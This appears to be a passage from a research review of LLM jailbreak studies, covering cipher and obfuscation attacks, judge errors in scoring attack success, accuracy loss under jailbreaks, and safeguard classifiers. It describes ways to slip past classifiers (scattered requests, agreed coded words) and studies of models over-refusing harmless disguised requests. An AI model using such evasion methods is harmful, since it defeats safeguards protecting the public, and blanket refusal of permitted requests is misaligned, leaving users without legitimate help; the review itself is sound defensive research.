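Published classifications divide encoded and disguised requests differently. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, treats encodings, little-used languages and structural disguises as separate categories. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also counts paraphrasing as obfuscation, which would include much of the research on indirect wording. Many speakers of Arabic and Hindi type in Latin letters every day, so unusual text isn't always an attempt at evasion.

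### Why a disguise can fail

A disguised request produces harmful help only if the model recovers its meaning ($R$), doesn't refuse, and then writes something usable:

$$P(\text{harmful help})=P(R)\times P(\text{no refusal}\mid R)\times P(\text{usable}\mid R,\text{no refusal})$$

Suppose a weak model decodes 5% of disguised requests, never refuses those, and gives usable help with half of them. The disguise then works on 2.5% of requests. Now suppose a stronger model decodes 90%, refuses 30% of those, and gives usable help with 80% of the rest. It is far more vulnerable, because the disguise works on about 50% of requests. If better safety training makes the stronger model refuse 99% of the requests it decodes, the disguise works on less than 1%.

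The model in the middle is a case of mismatched generalization, since it can read the disguise but its safety training doesn't respond.

### The first cipher and text-art studies, and what came after

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no natural, relevant answers under three English ciphers, while its GPT-4 gave them 24%, 86% and 94% of the time. With the most successful English encoding, an average of 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unsafe, compared with 72.1% of GPT-4's.

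The encoding may not have been the main cause of the unsafe answers. Prompts with similar surrounding material but no encoding worked about as well. On English requests about crime, they drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% to 73.4% for the real ciphers.

In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested text art on five model families, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. GPT-4 was the best at recognizing single characters, but it identified only about 25% of them and 3% of strings of two to four characters. Text art still outperformed the other jailbreaks in the comparison on average. The researchers' explanation is that a model can often use the rest of the sentence to guess a word it can't read, so it may understand a request without decoding all of it.

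Standard disguises now rarely work on the frontier models tested so far. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, put 7,826 harmful requests through six fixed templates, which made 46,956 attempts per model. The templates included encodings, ciphers, split requests, role play and a request framed as an encyclopedia article. The templates succeeded on 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An attack in which another model kept rewriting the request succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time against the same two models, respectively.

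These rates are probably a little low, because the final judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged. Franco also didn't run the templates on Fable 5.1, which was less resistant to other attacks than Fable 5. Still, failure to read the text is unlikely to explain rates this close to zero, because Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, could already decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

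Some cipher attacks still work. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports successful cipher jailbreaks of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) describes encrypted instructions that got past safeguards in Grok and Gemini, though the instructions to Grok came from a web page, not the user.

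### Small models often misread the request

Most of the detailed tests of 2026 used small open models. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, wrote the same 300 harmful requests in seven forms and gave them to five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind, leaving out the few that the judge could not classify.

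| Form of the request | Harmful help | Safe answer | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emoji added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
| Lookalike letters | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Digits for letters, with emoji | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Several changes combined | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |
| Encoded | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |

Every disguise lowered the average rate of harmful help. Of the 343 requests that produced harmful help when stated plainly, none did when encoded; 299 led to misunderstandings and 34 to safe answers. In one misunderstanding, Mistral 7B wrote that it had decoded a hacking request, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce.

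The averages depend heavily on Mistral 7B, which gave 85% of all the harmful answers. Some forms also added emoji or turned the request into a question, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a single change. The judge was also more likely than a human annotator to label an answer as a misunderstanding.

A model that fails to understand a request may be unable to work out its meaning, or it may be able to but not do so while answering. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) separated these two cases in ten open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Each model received 200 harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, along with rewritten versions that put the Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters and replaced some of the English letters with digits.

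The average refusal rate fell from 93% to 25% for Arabic, from 93% to 32% for Hindi and from 98% to 48% for English. Off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 answers contained specific, usable harmful content. That share was no higher than 4.5% for any model on any rewritten form. A judge that only looked for refusals would therefore wrongly report a very successful jailbreak.

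To test whether the models could read the rewritten requests, Bin Safi asked them to pick each request's meaning from four similar options. The score came from the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a refusal could not affect it. Qwen3-4B identified 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, where guessing would give 25%. It refused 5% of those requests when asked to answer them, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

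This test may overstate how well the models could decode the requests, because recognizing a meaning among four options is easier than working it out unaided. Even when a model had picked the right meaning, it refused the request only 18% of the time. This suggests that $P(R)$ depends on what a model does while answering, and that its ability to decode a request when asked doesn't reliably show what it does then.

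### A 62.3% success rate for obfuscation

Niloy and Rahaman reached an apparently opposite result in November 2026. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on five families of attack, using 50 prompts per family. Their main judge, Phi-4, labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused, and the first two counted as success. Obfuscation succeeded most often, averaging 62.3%, followed by hypothetical framing at 53.4%, role play at 14.0%, commands to override the rules at 8.0% and direct requests at 7.7%.

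Only about 25 of the 350 obfuscation answers (7.1%) received the "harmful" label, or roughly one in nine of those counted as successes. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful answers as successes after seeing the judge's results. They call the figure provisional, and a first check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

The families also don't appear to be matched. Each had its own 50 prompts, and the paper doesn't say they were built from the same underlying requests, so the gap between 62.3% and 7.7% can't be read as the effect of disguise.

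The obfuscation rates for individual models are also oddly similar. They ranged from 56% to 72% across the seven models, while the rates for hypothetical framing ranged from 18% to 94%. If the models differed in how well they read disguised text and how readily they refused, their obfuscation rates should have varied more. A judge that gave partial credit to vague or half-decoded answers could produce this pattern. The judge, Phi-4, was given only the first 500 characters of each answer and was also one of the seven models tested.

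Other studies found much lower rates on some of the same models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that three simple text disguises succeeded on at most 9.0% of requests to Llama 3 8B, compared with 64% for obfuscation in Niloy and Rahaman's test of the same model. The two studies used different disguises and requests. Even so, the 62.3% is best read as the share of answers in which a lenient judge saw something harmful.

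### How the choice of judge changes the result

Niloy and Rahaman also scored every answer with a rule that counted it as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase or was under 50 characters. The table gives the success rates across all five families.

| Model | Rule | Phi-4, harmful or partly harmful | Phi-4, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
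| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable model by the rule, and more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3-8B, but the two were nearly equal by Phi-4's labels. Much of the apparent gap came from the curly-apostrophe error mentioned earlier, which produced at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 "successes". Without them, its rate would be about 21%.

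The same thing can happen with any judge that makes different errors on different models. If a model's true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, the expected ASR is

$$E(\text{ASR})=\alpha t+(1-\alpha)f$$

Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge catches every real success. If it also wrongly counts 2% of one model's failures and 25% of the other's as successes, their measured rates will be about 22% and 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example, in which two equally robust systems have expected rates of 46% and 60%.

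Disguised requests make such errors more likely because models often give confused answers to them. The widest gap between judges reported earlier, 96.0% against 2.7%, came from requests that Nguyen and colleagues had translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They read 50 of the answers from one model, Vicuna, and 31 merely translated the request back into English, which phrase matching can count as a success.

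More capable judges also disagree. Franco had five frontier models judge the same 6,840 flagged answers, and the share labelled harmful ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. The judging instructions also affect the results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several evaluation methods on one judge model and found that their agreement with human labels varied substantially. Methods that split the judgement into parts generally agreed more closely.

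### Harmless requests in the same disguise

A low success rate can also mislead, because a model might refuse anything that looks encoded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* by applying the same disguise, lookalike letters, to harmless requests on similar topics. The table shows the percentage of requests that four open models refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
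|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, so its refusals didn't depend on whether a request was harmful, while Qwen still distinguished between the two fairly well. A test with only harmful requests would not show this difference, and Llama would score slightly higher than Qwen.

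Llama refused largely because the prompt around the request described the text as encoded. When the prompt included that description but the request contained no disguised characters, Llama refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 12% for Qwen. The effect also depends on the type of disguise. In a second style of lettering, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

Testing only harmful requests can also hide progress. Between the first and last stages of Tülu 3's post-training, its refusal rate fell only slightly on disguised harmful requests, from 99% to 94%, but dropped from 79% to 48% on disguised harmless ones. The model had therefore become much better at telling the two apart.

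### Reminders, filters and decoding first

Niloy and Rahaman tried four defences on two of their models, using ten obfuscation prompts and ten role-play prompts. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Blocking suspicious keywords | 35% | 25% |
| Safety reminder in the instructions | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the request first | 60% | 5% |
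| Blocking unusual-looking text | 50% | 45% |

The reminder appears to work best, but the evidence is weak. Each prompt accounts for five percentage points, and the results don't separate obfuscation from role play. The scores also come from the faulty rule. If the reminder changed how Llama worded its refusals, the rule might have detected refusals it had previously missed, which would make the defence look better than it was.

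Niloy and Rahaman also didn't measure how often the reminder made models refuse harmless requests. The other three defences blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

Bin Safi's results suggest a more targeted fix in which the model rewrites the request in its normal script and then answers the rewritten version. Across five models and three kinds of rewriting, this raised the refusal rate in 11 of 15 cases. The largest gain was for Gemma-3-4B on Hindi in Latin letters, where refusal rose from 34% to 86%. Gains were smaller for Arabic, which has no standard spelling in Latin letters and was decoded less accurately by the models.

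If an attacker uses a disguise that the model decodes badly, the model may also fail to give harmful help. When a decoding error turned a harmful word into a harmless one, the models answered the harmless version, and at most 2% of answers in any of the 15 cases contained specific harmful content.

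## How much accuracy models keep under disguise and format demands

A model can fail to refuse and still give no useful help, like the small model that decoded a hacking request and answered with a recipe for tomato sauce. Researchers measure how much ability a model keeps under a jailbreak by asking it questions with known answers, with and without the jailbreak, and comparing the scores. They call the drop in scores the *jailbreak tax*.

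If a model answers a share $A_0$ of the questions correctly when asked plainly and a share $A_J$ through a jailbreak, then

$$\text{absolute tax}=A_0-A_J\qquad\qquad\text{relative tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}$$

Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but averaged 39.1% when jailbroken. That is a drop of 25.5 points, or about 39% of its original score. The percentage may understate the loss, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. Haiku's score above chance fell from 39.6 points to 14.1, a loss of 64%.

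### Where the idea came from

In 2024, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their StrongREJECT score is zero for both such answers and refusals, so a low score doesn't show whether the model was unwilling or unable to help.

Two experiments tested how 37 jailbreaks affect a model's ability to answer well, separately from its willingness to answer. The first sent harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained it to undo its safety training, so that differences in its scores would reflect ability. The second applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers. Part of this link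 may come from how refusals were counted, because phrase matching can mistake a garbled answer for compliance.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax" and measured it on questions with checkable answers. They used either an instruction or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless maths or biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training to produce refusals, and reworded school maths problems to mention dangerous things. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems unsolvable, they also wrote versions that mentioned harmless oddities such as unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version.

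The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. Attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt reduced accuracy on school maths by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with example answers reduced it only a little. Telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse didn't reduce accuracy at all, which shows that the instruction itself hadn't damaged the model's ability. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

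The same kind of rewriting attack was among the most effective in the tests by Souly and colleagues. Both results can be right, because their benchmark, StrongREJECT, rates how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but answered 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20. Rewriting can also ruin a maths problem by changing a detail that wouldn't matter in an open-ended request.

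### The tax on newer Claude models

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role play and injected instructions. Most of the 28 came from people who had been attacking Anthropic's deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on attacks from academic papers. The models took five multiple-choice tests covering biology and other sciences.

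The researchers tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would also experiment. They calculated accuracy over all the questions, counting refusals as wrong answers, whereas Nikolić and colleagues had left refusals out.

The table shows averages over the five tests, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues publish.

| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Points lost | Relative tax |
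|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

About two-thirds of the points Opus 4.6 lost at maximum thinking came from a single test, CloningScenarios, which asks about multi-step laboratory procedures. Thinking raised the model's plain score on that test from 75.8% to 97.0%, but its jailbroken score rose only from 62.7% to 73.2%. Without this test, the relative tax would be about 3.5%. The test's plain scores are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests it has only 33 questions, so this result deserves less weight than the size of the gap implies.

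Zhu and colleagues link the size of the tax to three things:

- **Decoding ability:** In a check of answers from three of the models, success at decoding the question correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). The tax from ciphers fell gradually as models improved. For the other jailbreaks, it fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low.
- **Reasoning demand:** Reasoning before answering added 25 points to plain scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on WMDP Bio, a test of biological knowledge. The average relative tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio.
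- **Added length:** Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to cost more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This held for ciphers and for other jailbreaks separately.

The link between accuracy loss and the amount of reasoning a test requires is based on five tests that also differ in subject and length. The link was weak for Haiku 4.5, which lost about a third of its accuracy on every test. Haiku may often have failed to read the question, so the amount of reasoning required would have hardly mattered. The apparent effect of a jailbreak's length may also be due to its complexity, since jailbreaks with several layers of disguise and instructions are usually long.

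The smaller accuracy loss in more capable models seems to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found no improvement between Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the discrepancy. A cipher preserves the question for any model that can decode it, so a better model can recover more. But a rewriting attack can change or drop part of the question, and even a more capable model can't recover what was lost. The strongest Claude models are also far more capable than any Llama 3.1 model.

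### What the scores can say about harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying, in safety cases for frontier models, on the claim that jailbreaks are less worrying because they make the model worse at its task. Their results support this advice. An attacker also wouldn't choose an average jailbreak. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under one attack, which an automated search had optimized to get past safeguard classifiers.

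Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the advice doesn't mean that all of them are dangerous in practice. The evidence also comes only from tests of Claude models by Anthropic's own researchers, though a finding that jailbroken models stay capable doesn't make the company look good.

Multiple-choice science questions are good for measuring how much accuracy models keep under disguise and format demands because the right answers are known and models will answer them without a jailbreak. They can show whether a model can still recall what it knows and reason with it, but they are much less informative about whether it would write a complete and correct plan for something harmful. In some versions of the test, the question was encoded but the answer options that followed were in plain text, which may have helped the model guess the question. The questions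 were also harmless, so the researchers had to assume that a model loses about as much accuracy on harmful ones.

Small losses in accuracy could also add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 67% of attempts, but a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in only 36%. A model that can check its work would do better.

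In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question tests. The 40% figure is rough because the agents only sometimes followed the instruction to keep their own work disguised, but it is still a reason not to assume that losses on longer tasks match those on question tests. The loss is weak support for a safety case, though, because attackers might find jailbreaks that impair agents less.

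### What a format demand costs on harmless tasks

Format demands can lower accuracy even when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. The cause could be the request itself, which makes the model reason and format at once, or the software that enforces the format. Studies from 2026 disagree about which matters more.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy loss to asking for a format rather than enforcing it. They tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing, in four formats including JSON. To separate the two effects, they kept the prompt the same and switched enforcement on or off. On the three reasoning tests, asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six open models by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a significant loss, 36 had a significant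 loss even without enforcement.

Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when asked to answer in a particular format. But when software enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The table shows the accuracy of three open models on 200 school maths problems.

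| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The title claims too much. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 25.3 points for Llama but by only 1.2 and 4.4 points for the other two models, and Verma calls the result for gpt-oss-20b noisy. The chapter doesn't explain why Llama's accuracy fell so much more, but it makes a good case for testing the particular model a developer plans to use.

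### Why the studies disagree

Format demands seem to hurt accuracy more on harder tasks. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Asking it for JSON raised its score on Verma's school maths problems by 4.2 points but lowered its score on the competition maths used by Lee and colleagues by 9.1. Enforcing the format then lowered its score by 1.2 points on the school problems and by a further 6.5 on the competition problems.

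Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, explains this pattern by proposing that a format does little harm until a task brings a model close to its limits. On hard maths, a long and detailed JSON schema cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, although the same model had lost nothing in *The Format Tax*. Much of the drop came from a limit on answer length, which cut off 49% of the JSON answers. Quadrupling the limit brought accuracy back up to 84.0%. A schema with a single field for reasoning caused no loss.

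Cut-off answers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even though none of its answers were cut off. Fan's claim that stronger models lose little accuracy is less well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the detailed schema at first, but 60% and 63% in reruns. Fan attributes this to changes in the company's service, which is possible but hard to check. The study didn't test formats enforced by a grammar, so it can explain why the accuracy lost when a format is requested varies, but not what happened to Verma's Llama.

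The scoring matters too. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt and the reasoning must stay the same, and the grammar must allow the correct answer $Y^*$. Let $Z_t$ be the probability that the model gives to all the allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. Enforcement changes the probability of the correct answer to

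$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(Y^*)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, and the product of the $Z_t$ is 0.8, enforcement raises the probability to 75%.

In the proof, a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure, so enforcing the format improves measured accuracy by preventing such answers. Lee and colleagues tried to recover correct answers from badly formatted output, which left fewer failures for enforcement to prevent. The proof also covers only the final answer. If the grammar applies to the reasoning as well, enforcement can help or hurt accuracy, and Verma's result for Llama could be a case where it hurt.

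Researchers agree more on how to reduce the accuracy loss than on what causes it. In 72 comparisons by Lee and colleagues, letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format significantly improved accuracy in 42 and significantly worsened it in two. Fan found that reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost.

Simple rules about wording can also make answers worse. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, told models to avoid commas, the word "the" or other common features of text while answering harmless questions. Across seven models, ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 14% to 48%. In a check on three of the models, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims.

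Some jailbreaks also forbid particular words, as in the rules against refusal wording that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023. Such rules may make answers less detailed as well as making refusals less likely. A judge that scores answers one at a time, as StrongREJECT does, could easily miss this loss of detail. The measured drop in quality was only 3.5% when a judge model scored answers one at a time, but 23% when it compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side.

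### Separating request from enforcement for refusals

Even if enforcing a format usually reduces accuracy only slightly, it could affect refusals a lot. The proof in *Constrained Decoding* applies only when the grammar allows the correct answer. For a harmful request, the correct answer is usually a refusal, which a grammar may not allow.

In the main experiments on harmful requests, Zhang, Lu and Li compared free answers with answers under an enforced code grammar, and Epifantsev and colleagues compared multiple-choice prompts with and without an instruction to reply with a single letter. Neither study measured how much enforcing a format adds to the effect of asking for it.

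Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, comes closer, using harmless requests that models should sometimes decline. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten tools, or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. The prompt stayed the same across three conditions: the models answered freely, the software stopped them after one line, or the software also restricted them to the ten tool names and "None".

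The extra condition was needed because a grammar controls both where an answer ends and which words it can contain. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the rate of correct "None" answers by 20.0 points, and the restriction raised it by 19.5 points. Comparing only free and restricted answers would have shown almost no effect. In English, the same restriction lowered the rate from 59.0% to 35.5%, even though "None" was still allowed.

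Most of the improvements came from making answers readable. The restriction turned 698 wrong responses into a correct "None", and 545 of those had contained no readable answer. An enforced format with a refusal option might similarly produce clearer refusals without making a model better at recognizing harm.

The design would suit a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, although declining to use an unsuitable tool is a different behavior and the largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters. Each harmful request could go to the same model in plain form, with a format demand, with the format enforced and a refusal allowed, and with the format enforced and no refusal allowed. The length limit would have to stay the same, and the judge would need to check both whether the model refused and whether any help it gave was correct.

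## Classifiers that read the request and the answer together

SafeStyle and CodeShield retrain the model, while a safeguard classifier runs separately from it and can block a harmful answer the model fails to refuse. Anthropic has described two generations of such a system in detail.

### One classifier for requests and another for answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. They trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what content to allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A model trained only to be helpful wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then varied these examples by translating and paraphrasing them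 and by adding known jailbreaks.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check of the whole text.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a domain. Participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, but none got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

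The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

### What separate checks miss

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. An input classifier can miss a request whose parts are scattered through a long, mostly harmless text, because the request doesn't appear as a sentence until the model assembles it. An output classifier can miss an answer written in coded words, because it isn't given the question that explains them.

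Suppose a filter is meant to block plans for a surprise party, and the user and the model have agreed to call the cake "the parcel" and the party "the meeting". The answer "put the parcel in the fridge before the meeting" looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request.

Such disguises make the model less accurate. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But the loss varies, and attackers can look for disguises that reduce accuracy less. The safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for wouldn't be enough here, because even a very capable output classifier lacks information that the model has.

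### Checking the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which works as follows:

1. It reads the request alone and can block it immediately.
2. As the model writes, it reads each new batch of tokens together with the request and the answer so far.
3. If its score passes the threshold at any point, the software stops the answer.

A request scattered in pieces often becomes detectable once the model starts answering, because the answer tends to put the pieces back together. Coded words are also easier to recognize next to the text that defines them. The software saves the classifier's earlier computations, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every batch.

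The researchers made the exchange classifier by letting an input classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5 read the answers too, with no special training. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of input and output classifiers, in which the output classifier was a smaller model. The new design therefore checked answers with both more context and a larger model, and the tests didn't separate the effects of the two.

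### Reducing the cost

Most conversations are harmless, so running the full classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a *cascade*, a cheap screening classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the full one. If screening costs $c_1$ per exchange, the full check costs $c_2$, and a share $r$ of exchanges goes on to the full check, the average cost is

$$c_1+r\,c_2$$

In the first version, screening used about a third as much compute as the full check and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. Together, the two steps therefore used about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of the compute needed to run the full check on all traffic.

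When the screening classifier wrongly flags an exchange, the full classifier checks it, so the screening classifier can be oversensitive without refusing harmless requests. A miss is more serious because the full classifier never sees the exchange. The researchers set the threshold so that the screening classifier flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming.

They then replaced the screening classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

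$$p_t=\sigma(a\cdot\psi_t+b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the model's internal state across all its layers, $a$ and $b$ are learned values, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. For Gemma 3 27B, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless sentences, after which only one turns harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared beginning. The researchers avoided this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens and giving the error at each position a weight of

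$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before it becomes a probability, and $\tau$ was set to 1. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −2 and 3, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. Training therefore concentrates on the places that look most harmful. The probe can treat an innocent beginning as innocent, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty.

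On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining them worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. One plausible reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's interpretation of a disguised text, whereas a separate classifier has to work out the meaning itself. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, though, and because the attacks were recorded, nobody was adapting them to get past it.

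In the final system, the probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. The verdict on those exchanges combines both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average compute per exchange of about 5.5% of a full check. That is about an eighth of the first cascade's 43%, which matches the reduction the researchers report.

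The table shows the costs and refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems.

| System | Model it guarded | Cost relative to separate classifiers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

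If the separate classifiers still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

The 0.05% flag rate, or one query in 2,000, comes from a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It counts all flagged queries, presumably including some harmful ones, so it isn't a false alarm rate. It also averages over all users, and people who work in chemistry or biology probably see far more flags than others.

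The paper's comparison of this figure with the 0.38% reported in 2025 exaggerates the improvement from the new design. The researchers' own version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two intermediate systems.

### How strong is the red-teaming evidence?

Participants in a bounty program tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A *high-risk vulnerability* was an attack that got answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A language model graded the detail against a checklist for each question.

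The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on luck. If they turn up independently and at a constant rate, and the expected number is $\mu$, the probability of finding exactly $k$ follows the Poisson distribution:

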